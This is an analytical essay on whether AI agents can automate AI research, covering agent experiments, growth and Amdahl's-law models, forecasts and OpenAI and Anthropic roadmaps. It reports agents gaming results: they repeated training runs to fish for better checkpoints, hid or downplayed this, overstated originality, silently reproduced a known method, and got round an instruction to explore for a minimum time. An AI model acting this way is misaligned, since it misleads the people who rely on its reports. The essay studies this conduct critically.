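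Anthropic extended the approach in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic says the agents trained the models to do better on public benchmarks for each failure. People had therefore already identified each problem and found a way to measure it. For a failure that nobody has noticed yet, an agent would first have to do both itself.

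### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether agents could produce an advance comparable to a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Models were asked to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, but the two models in the main test had never seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, enough to run eight GPUs for about two weeks, and no internet access.

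By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it slowed training considerably, and at similar training times its legitimate gains were 15% of SDPO's. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods that it had access to. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, and Fable 5 described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training). If an agent trains ten models with a method that does nothing and reports the best one, that model will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level by chance. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both models also presented their methods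 as more original than they were. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand, which reduces the benefit of automating research.

Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. They did better but still didn't match the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. A model evidently had to know a good idea and also recognise that its own implementation might be the reason an experiment failed. Weaker models in Prime Intellect's contest had the same difficulty.

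The test covers only one human invention, and another might have been easier to find. Kirgis and colleagues also write that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. This could help explain its poor result, although the same model came first in Prime Intellect's contest. Owen and Bye expect agents to keep improving at this work, and think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

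### Two papers that the agents could not look up

In all of these experiments, someone had decided how to measure success. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents research questions with no score attached. They took a central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One author of each paper, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's work as if for the conference.

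One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about building a detector that warns when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional GPU credit, and full internet access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier research, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable final draft. In a survey that Kirgis and colleagues gave their co-authors beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

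The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They liked the agents' early ideas, which resembled the reviewers' own first approaches, and found a few minor results interesting. The agents went wrong mostly in how they tested those ideas and what they did after a test failed.

### Why did the authors reject the papers?

The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. They began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a few hand-picked or artificial examples, and dropped it when the result was weak. They repeated this with less ambitious hypotheses and ended up with the least interesting one. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap", since a few failed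 attempts do not show that every attempt must fail.

The agent working on personas had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours because an early test looked promising. Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too early in practice runs and had told these agents to explore for a minimum time, but both agents found a way to finish early.

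When criticized, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats rather than starting again. Each agent could send its draft to another AI system for review, and across fifteen rounds these reviews never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but mixed the serious ones with many small ones. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, said its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

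The agents also managed their time and money badly. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

The choice of model and harness does not seem to explain these failures. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Sol made many of the same mistakes. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. It clearly improved on the earlier agents in one way, by finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted. They had relied mostly on artificial ones.

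Sol also reported its negative result honestly here, although it had inflated its score in Epoch AI's test. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to deceive in the main runs. Agents may be more likely to cheat when they have a single number to beat than when they have an open question to answer, but two experiments aren't enough to establish that.

### How much can two rejected papers show?

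The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The AI reviewers, which had no approach of their own to favor, mostly gave the drafts a "weak reject", so the human verdicts were harsher but broadly consistent with theirs. The core research team is also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. It acknowledges this, and has released the reviews along with the agents' records for the paper that is now public.

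Other AI-written papers have passed peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents the AI Scientist, a system that comes up with an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the system's developers had entered three papers. If each had an average chance, the probability that at least one would pass was 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. In 2025, a stricter conference accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, into its main programme, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Nobody knows how many papers were rejected for each success like that, whereas Kirgis and colleagues reported every run.

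How much the failures matter depends on how much of AI progress requires open-ended research. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by members of the same research team, agrees that progress may speed up where success is easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, but doubts that this would be enough for AI to improve itself in all areas. The speedrun gives each side some support. Shallow and moderate ideas produced most of the gain, but the contest's best-known contribution to large models, Muon, came from original research.

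### Can anyone measure research taste?

The agents' worst mistakes were failures of research taste, such as trusting a weak result or sticking with a dead end. Anthropic's next-step test is meant to measure a small part of research taste. When the researcher had chosen a poor next step, Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better one 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, Claude models suggested a better step only about 20% of the time.

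Both figures depend heavily on how Anthropic selected the moments. Suppose two people each roll a die, and the higher roll wins. The second person wins 75% of the rounds in which the first rolled a 1 or a 2, but about 8% of those in which the first rolled a 5 or a 6, even though neither has an advantage. In the same way, a second researcher as good as the first would probably do well on the first researcher's bad moments and poorly on the good ones.

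To find out whether Claude has better judgment than a researcher, Anthropic would need to show the same moments to other researchers, or choose moments without knowing how they turned out. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because Anthropic tested every model on the same moments. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the best score on moments when a researcher was about to make a mistake rose by 13 percentage points, so Claude improved at spotting a better way forward in those cases.

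Choosing what to research is a larger decision, and selection could distort a test of that too. Suppose ten models each looked at 100 pairs of research proposals and had to pick the one experts preferred in each pair. A model that guessed would average 50%, but would often score at least five points higher or lower. If all ten guessed independently, the best of them would score about 58% on average, so a top score of 60% would be weak evidence that any of the models could tell good proposals from bad ones.

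Some of the newest models can notice when an experiment shows that their assumptions are wrong. Clark describes a test in which an agent has to work out how a sample of unknown material conducts heat. The agent has a computer simulation and the results of one heating experiment, and can run up to four more. In some versions, the simulation leaves out real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample, and the agent has to discover this. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, reliably found the missing physics at their default settings. This is a relevant improvement, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested rarely questioned their assumptions. But further measurements can reveal the correct answer to the heat problem, while it may take years to find out which of two research proposals was better.

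## What would a closed loop of AI-built AI require?

In a closed loop, AI systems do every step of building the next model. Agents already do some of the steps well, but the loop stays open if even one step needs a person. For example, an agent that writes flawless training code still needs a person if it can't tell which experiment is worth running.

| What the loop needs | What AI has done so far | What people still supply |
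|---|---|---|
| Choosing directions | Suggested better next steps within some investigations | The research agenda and the division of computing power |
| Inventing methods | Improved and combined known methods | Most fundamentally new ones |
| Running large training runs | Watched runs, diagnosed crashes, helped post-train a smaller model | Decisions to start, change or stop a frontier run |
| Obtaining data and training tasks | Produced synthetic data, begun to help build tasks | Expert knowledge and measurements of the physical world |
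| Judging the successor | Run tests and graded answers | The choice of what counts as better |
| Keeping its goals as intended | Reduced known kinds of bad behaviour in small models | The goals, and the search for unknown failures |
| Securing chips and energy | Made better use of existing chips | Money, contracts, factories and power stations |

The widest gap is in choosing directions, where Anthropic still sees a large difference between Claude and skilled people. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's AI R&D led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but that the fully autonomous share was still zero.

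Choosing a research direction at a large company also involves persuading other people. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball describes a researcher who refines an idea for months, recruits colleagues and persuades managers to provide computing time. Ball expects this to be much harder to automate than coding. A laboratory run by AI systems might avoid office politics, but it would still have to decide which ideas get scarce computing time.

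### Training runs and data

Anthropic's figure of zero also suggests that people took part in all of its large training runs. Frontier runs are poorly suited to learning by trial and error because each one occupies many chips for weeks or months and is too expensive to repeat casually. Software detects a crash immediately, but the effects of a bad mix of training data may not appear until the run is over.

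A closed loop would also require companies to let AI models run experiments from start to finish. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that companies are unlikely to set aside billions of dollars of computing power for this. A model might therefore be able to manage a frontier run long before a company allows it to.

Producing training data is only partly automated. The pseudonymous blogger invertedpassion (2026) writes in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that AI companies buy thousands of simulated work tasks for reinforcement learning from an industry now worth about $10 billion. To teach a model about cross-border company buyouts, for example, a supplier hires someone who does them for a living. The expert designs realistic documents and spreadsheets and sets the criteria for success. Agents can speed this up, for instance by interviewing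 the expert, but the knowledge still comes from a person.

Work on pretraining data looks easier to automate. Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han compared public datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. Patel (2026) explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the main improvements were better ways to filter text and generate synthetic data. Machine learning researchers do that work without experts from other fields, so an AI that could replace them could probably do it too. But Ball points out that training robots may require recordings of the physical world that AI researchers can't collect by themselves.

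### How would the loop know that a successor is better?

Patel argues that AI research has many measures of success that a program can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. An AI system could try thousands of changes and keep those that improve the scores.

Cindy Wu objects that most of the work is defining a good measure. Turning a vague goal into a number that a model can't score well on without meeting the goal takes data and judgment, and mistakes are hard to fix later. Patel answers that real advances are general, so they improve results on many measures at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first developed to improve translation and turned out to work for text and images generally.

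OpenAI's recent figures support Wu on this point, because its models suddenly got better at predicting text without a matching jump in their scores on Epoch AI's capability index. A loop that measured successors by text prediction alone would have recorded a dramatic acceleration. Using many measures helps, but a person or an AI system still has to decide how much each one matters.

Unlike the other conditions, keeping a successor's goals as intended is not necessary for the loop to run. Each model would be more capable than the last but might not do what people wanted. If a method preserved a model's goals 99% of the time in each generation, the chance of at least one failure over ten generations would be about 10%. Anthropic says it is least certain about this part. It thinks today's rare misbehaviour could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, or that capable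 models could find solutions people have missed.

### The last tenth of the work

The formula for Amdahl's law is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that AI can take over, and *s* is the factor by which AI speeds up that share. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole project runs about 5.3 times as fast, or 1 / (0.1 + 0.09).

| Share AI takes over | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI takes no time |
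|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

With agents ten times faster than people, going from 90% to full automation less than doubles a project's overall speed. With agents a hundred times faster, the same step makes the project about eleven times as fast. The remaining human work and the time experiments take to run therefore matter more as agents get faster.

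Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research taste, because people would spend most of their time setting directions, which is a small part of the work, and each person would steer far more research than before. Amdahl's law supports the claim that each person would steer more research, but not the claim that progress would keep compounding. If setting directions takes 5% of the work and people do nothing else, each of them can steer up to twenty times as much research, but no more than that unless the human share keeps shrinking.

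### When would progress feed on itself?

Amdahl's law treats the speed of the workers as given, whereas a closed loop would keep improving them. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find further improvements. But they find the easy ones first. A standard model from economics includes both effects:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

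*A* is the efficiency of the software, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *c* is a constant. λ is 1 if doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

In a closed loop with a fixed number of chips, AI does all the research, so doubling *A* also doubles *L*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if the ratio *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took a year and λ were 1.

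| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

When *r* is 2, all the doublings together take about 41 months, at which point the formula gives an infinite value. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula must stop applying before then, for example because the software approaches a physical limit.

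In a paper for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Eth examined whether *r* is above 1. If software has been improving at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. They found that software efficiency was probably growing faster than the research labour needed to sustain that growth, which puts *r* above 1. They concluded that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even without additional computing power.

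The main difficulty is that companies were also buying more chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a company's algorithms become about four times as efficient each year, which is two doublings. If research labour doubled each year and caused all of that gain, *r* would be 2. But if computing power for experiments quadrupled each year and mattered as much as labour, research input would have doubled one and a half times a year, and *r* for labour and computing power together would be 2/1.5, or about 1.33. In a loop with fixed chips, only labour would grow, so the effective *r* would be half that, or 0.67, and the same history would imply that progress slows down. Davidson and Eth treat the fixed amount of computing power as a major obstacle.

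### Software alone, or chips as well?

The loop that Davidson and Eth describe involves only software. It needs no new factories, so it could start as soon as AI systems can do all the research, and it could move quickly. The chips it starts with limit how many AI researchers can work at once and how many experiments they can run.

A broader loop would include designing, manufacturing and powering chips. In the last example, if every doubling of software efficiency also doubled the number of chips, the effective *r* would rise from 0.67 to 2, and progress would speed up again. More chips would run more AI researchers and give them more computing power for experiments.

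Each cycle of this loop would take much longer, because factories and power lines take years to build. Anthropic says that AI progress might be limited by chip manufacturing, electricity grid expansion and the connections between chips, among other things, rather than by intelligence itself. It expects that if AI became able to build its own successors, the pace of progress would depend entirely on computing power and how quickly AI found ways to use it more efficiently.

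Some forecasters model both loops. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier models, one by Davidson and one by Epoch AI. Both divide software and hardware research into many tasks and estimate how much more capable AI must become to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. But a task list can't show how long a company would wait for a building permit or grid transformers.

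### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

Whether a software loop could accelerate depends heavily on how much thinking can replace experiments. Researchers with more time can design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop bad ones early. But some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and it may be impossible to predict which by thinking alone.

Ryan Greenblatt uses a formula of the kind that economists call Cobb-Douglas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives it as

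software progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

In this formula, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power, though with diminishing returns. A stricter model with the same weights is

software progress = 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/computing power)

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with computing power as the part that doesn't speed up. In the strictest model, each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, so extra labour is useless once computing power runs short. With labour and computing power both starting at 1 and computing power held there, the three models give very different results:

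| Model | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | 3.5 | 12.6 | No limit |
| Labour replaces little computing power | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Labour replaces no computing power | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Past trends are a weak guide to which is right. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) points out that OpenAI's computing power for research and the time horizons of its models both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025. In the paper's model, time horizons grow in proportion to computing power, so slower growth in computing power would slow the growth of time horizons. But other inputs, such as the number of researchers, also grew over those years, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of computing power.

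A more recent test comes from research at Anthropic. If labour cannot replace any computing power, AI help with research could have doubled the company's pace only if its computing power for experiments also grew faster. Tadepalli argues that this computing power probably did grow faster. A company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to give them more chips, since their ideas need testing to be of much use. Allowing for the extra computing power lowers AI's share of the speed-up from METR's estimate of about 80% to less than half.

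AI might still be partly responsible for the extra chips, if Anthropic bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive. But if Anthropic's speed-up needed more chips as well as more AI labour, a software loop without more chips could not simply continue it.

Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had the best view of these bottlenecks and found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

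The strictest model of research labour, in which one kind of work cannot replace another, fits the evidence poorly. Kwa considered what would happen if researchers had spent half their time coding and needed a fixed amount of other work for every line of code. Even instant coding could then have no more than doubled their output of code, but Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much. This is not direct evidence about chips, but it is a reason not to assume that the slowest step sets a hard limit, because people change how they work.

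### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

How much more work must researchers be getting done for Anthropic's overall progress to have doubled? Cotra estimates about ten times as much, in four steps:

1. AI has roughly doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve. This takes METR's estimate, and its judgment that AI is the main cause, as given.
2. A model's capability depends on training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and the first kept growing at its old pace. Algorithms must therefore account for the whole speed-up. If they had supplied half of past growth, they would now have to improve three times as fast. If they had supplied two thirds, the factor would be 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
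3. Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, in a Cobb-Douglas formula, and only labour has sped up. Progress in algorithms then grows with the square root of labour, so a factor of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
4. Several months of faster progress have already used up the easier ideas, while the human workforce has kept growing at about its old rate. Keeping up the new pace now takes more AI help than reaching it did, perhaps a tenfold uplift in all.

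Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that it is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. A tenfold uplift would be like giving each researcher ten days to work for every calendar day. That is more than a team of ten would usually add, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Kaplan's later statement that algorithms supplied most of the growth in capabilities points to a lower figure. If algorithms supplied 80%, they would have to improve 2.25 times as fast, which requires about 5 times the labour before the fourth step. If Anthropic also had twice as much computing power for experiments as its old trend would have given it, the upper figure of 9 in the third step would fall to 4.5.

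Another check is to run the calculation forwards from Kwa's estimate of a labour uplift of about 2.5, based on data for the second quarter of 2026. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, so if algorithms supply half of all progress, the overall pace rises by a factor of only 1.3. That matches the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for the year. Either researchers' uplift grew very quickly over the summer, or Kwa's estimate was too low, or AI caused less of the speed-up than METR thinks.

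Cotra considers it a reasonable default that the gains will compound, and calculates that extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. But as the fourth step of the calculation shows, if ideas keep getting harder to find, progress would slow down again under a constant tenfold uplift. For progress to keep accelerating, the uplift has to grow faster than the difficulty of the remaining ideas, which is the same comparison that *r* describes.

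### Why did one forecast move to 2027?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

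They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. By their definition, a company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers who could not use AI. That is close to a closed loop, though people might still have to provide the chips, the money and some of the data. They tried several methods:

| Method | When the superhuman AI researcher arrives |
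|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its R&D AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson that assumes a software loop takes off | Sometime in 2027 |
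| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

In the full model, AI automates research tasks, the faster research produces more capable AI, and that AI automates more tasks. Because many inputs are uncertain, the model is run many times with different values. It originally relied on METR's time horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain why they came to prefer coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They measure how quickly the gain above 1, which means no speedup, doubles and extend that trend. An uplift of 3 is a gain of 2, so one doubling of the gain takes the uplift to 5 and a second takes it to 9.

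After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that reproduced the speed-up. The median date in those runs was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required AI to have sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May, because the runs that met both conditions had slower growth.

Filtering runs against new evidence is sensible, but here it kept only runs that were very unlikely under the model. If the model leaves out something important, those runs may match the figure for the wrong reasons. In the median surviving run, AI research taste already equalled that of a typical researcher in September 2026. That is hard to accept given the rejected conference papers and Anthropic's own tests of its models' next steps.

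Several of the methods also rely on data from Anthropic, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3x. Agreement among the methods is therefore weaker evidence than the number of rows in the table suggests. Lifland and colleagues say their explanation of why the earlier model failed is highly preliminary, but they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

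### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Lambert agrees that AI is becoming central to its own development but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. According to Lambert, a runaway loop has to be closed, bring a bigger improvement with each generation, and not lose efficiency. Lambert expects three kinds of friction to interfere and calls the result "lossy self-improvement".

One is that agents are good at improving a single number, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert writes that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in achieving it without making the model worse at other things. Lambert also recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models, caused excitement but never changed how Lambert worked.

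The second friction is that extra agents add less and less. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents, and some can use thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. In the growth model, this means a low λ. The third friction is that people inside each company still compete for money and chips.

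Lambert's argument draws on the "complexity brake", an idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes, which amounts to a high β. His evidence included the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. But patent counts reflect laws and business habits as well as the difficulty of inventing, and they come from a time when better inventions did not produce more inventors.

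The evidence since Lambert's essay is mixed. Anthropic's doubled pace suggests that friction has not been strong enough to keep progress linear so far. But Lambert also predicted a big step in 2026 and warned that the start of an S-curve looks exponential. METR's speedrun tests, in which more spending on agents soon stopped helping, fit the prediction of diminishing returns. So does nostalgebraist's explanation of Anthropic's progress as a lasting but one-time change of pace.

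In Ball's illustration, a company's algorithms improve by 400% a year. If ten times as many researchers brought ten times the gains, the rate would rise to 4,000%. Ball thinks this is unlikely, because people may already have found most of the practical improvements. Automation might only double the rate, or raise it by a fifth to 480%.

### Is incremental work enough?

Lambert doubts that agents will produce the new kinds of methods needed for the next major advance. Anthropic and Patel think agents may not have to, since most progress comes from many small improvements. Patel expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

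Patel's main evidence comes from mathematics, where AI has solved problems that defeated leading mathematicians for decades. It did so largely through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research, because an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change improves its model, while mathematicians want to understand their subject.

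Patel gives the transformer as an example of a breakthrough that search might have found. Before the 2017 paper that introduced it, researchers already knew that attention, its central mechanism, could pass information across long texts. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. The parts did exist, but it is easier to see which ones belonged together when one already knows the answer. In Epoch AI's test, agents with access to the earlier research still failed to match a recent human method.

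A proof checker gives a definite answer for little money, whereas an AI experiment gives a noisy one and may need thousands of chips. An agent can search through a million possible proofs more easily than through a million large training runs, so Patel's argument is strongest for improvements that show up reliably in small experiments.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimated how much difficult judgment could delay the AI Futures Project's forecast. This variant of its model separates two skills. One is predicting whether a small experiment will also work at full scale, which a later training run can confirm. The other is knowing whether a better score means a more useful model, which may become clear only after people have used it.

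If AI improves equally fast at both skills, the model predicts that AI will first outperform top experts in June 2027. If its judgment improves only one sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029, so slow progress in judgment would delay the result by 20 months but not prevent it. This conclusion depends on the model's other assumptions, including that computing power keeps growing by about 180% a year.

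## What do the labs' roadmaps say?

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. OpenAI has set a date for an automated researcher, while Anthropic has described three possible futures without dating them. Both companies have also specified a rate of progress they would consider dangerous and promised to stop under certain conditions. Journalists often confuse missing a goal, making a wrong forecast, crossing a risk threshold and breaking a promise.

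### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two internal goals: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might completely fail to meet them.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

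An earlier description of the planned intern sounded more demanding. In March, Will Douglas Heaven interviewed Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for MIT Technology Review. A summary of the resulting article, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), describes an autonomous intern that can independently take on tasks of a few days. That fits "under human direction" if the person only sets the task. But OpenAI's usage data show that people stepped in during most successful tasks of four to eight hours, which are much shorter. "Independently" may be the summary's word and not Pachocki's, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI lowered its standard, but it does show how much the claim depends on the definition.

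The claim is plausible for well-specified tasks. METR found in its November update that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. OpenAI has not said what success rate a system needed to count as an intern, or how much help it could have, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

### The researcher due in March 2028

OpenAI's description of the second goal has changed too. The company now wants "an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions). Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, but OpenAI doesn't promise in its description that the system will choose the questions.

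According to the summary of Heaven's article, the 2028 system would consist of many agents working on problems too large or complex for people. Pachocki did not expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" by then, but argued that AI could transform research without matching people in every way. OpenAI could therefore reach its goal without a closed loop, since people could still choose the research agenda and approve every large training run.

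OpenAI says it prefers to keep people involved. People still make the main research decisions. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published the same day as OpenAI's figures, says the hard part of automating AI research is doing it while keeping people in the process of improvement.

OpenAI is less clear about what comes afterwards. It calls progress toward "aligned RSI" important for its mission but admits it doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely. It also says it shouldn't necessarily pursue rapid RSI, despite the benefits of automated research. Its main argument for going ahead is that an automated AI researcher can also work on safety. Similarly, Pachocki's strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against dangerous AI. Kahn finds this circular, because the answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument could still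 work if safety research sped up at least as much as everything else, but OpenAI says it cannot assume that.

Pachocki has also made a forecast, which is separate from the company's goal because someone at OpenAI could expect recursive self-improvement and still want the company to stop short of it. In *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary with the same main title as Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz reads the essay as predicting recursive self-improvement within a few years, based on internal results.

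### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a roadmap is the set of scenarios in *When AI builds itself*. The essay's timeline of how the company works ends with a stage called "Closing the loop", dated "20XX?".

In the first future, progress stalls. More computing power and data might not give AI systems the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and further progress would then need a new idea as important as the transformer. A shortage of chips or electricity could also stall progress. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, because every capability it can measure has kept following the same curve, but it expects large changes even if one happens. In its first weeks of use in a security programme, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and fixing them became harder than finding them.

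Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading for the second future, in which people still set directions and judge results. It suggests that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. These numbers are speculative. They imply that each employee would get 100 to 1,000 times as much done, whereas Anthropic's research staff reported a fourfold gain in March. Anthropic also describes new obstacles, such as employees producing far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

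In the third future, the closed loop, AI systems run an expanding "virtual lab". Anthropic expects such systems to be useful in the rest of science, though it notes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

These scenarios have no dates, so they are hard to prove wrong, but evidence could still favor one over another. If METR's time horizons clearly flattened, that would favor the first. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index could help distinguish the other two, because the fully autonomous share of the company's research was zero in August and would have to rise before AI systems could build their successors on their own.

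### How fast is too fast?

Three companies' safety policies cover AI research. These policies set thresholds, which are levels of ability or speed at which the company has said it will need stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by a superhuman research agent or by several months in which generational improvements, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, took a fifth of the time they took in 2024. If a model reached the "Critical" level before OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, the company would halt further development.

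OpenAI's goal is therefore close to its own "Critical" threshold. A supervised AI researcher that is merely competent would meet the March 2028 target and stay below the threshold. One that outperformed OpenAI's best scientists would probably cross it, even if a person approved each experiment, because the framework measures ability and speed. So the more successful the project is, the more likely OpenAI is to have to stop under its own rules.

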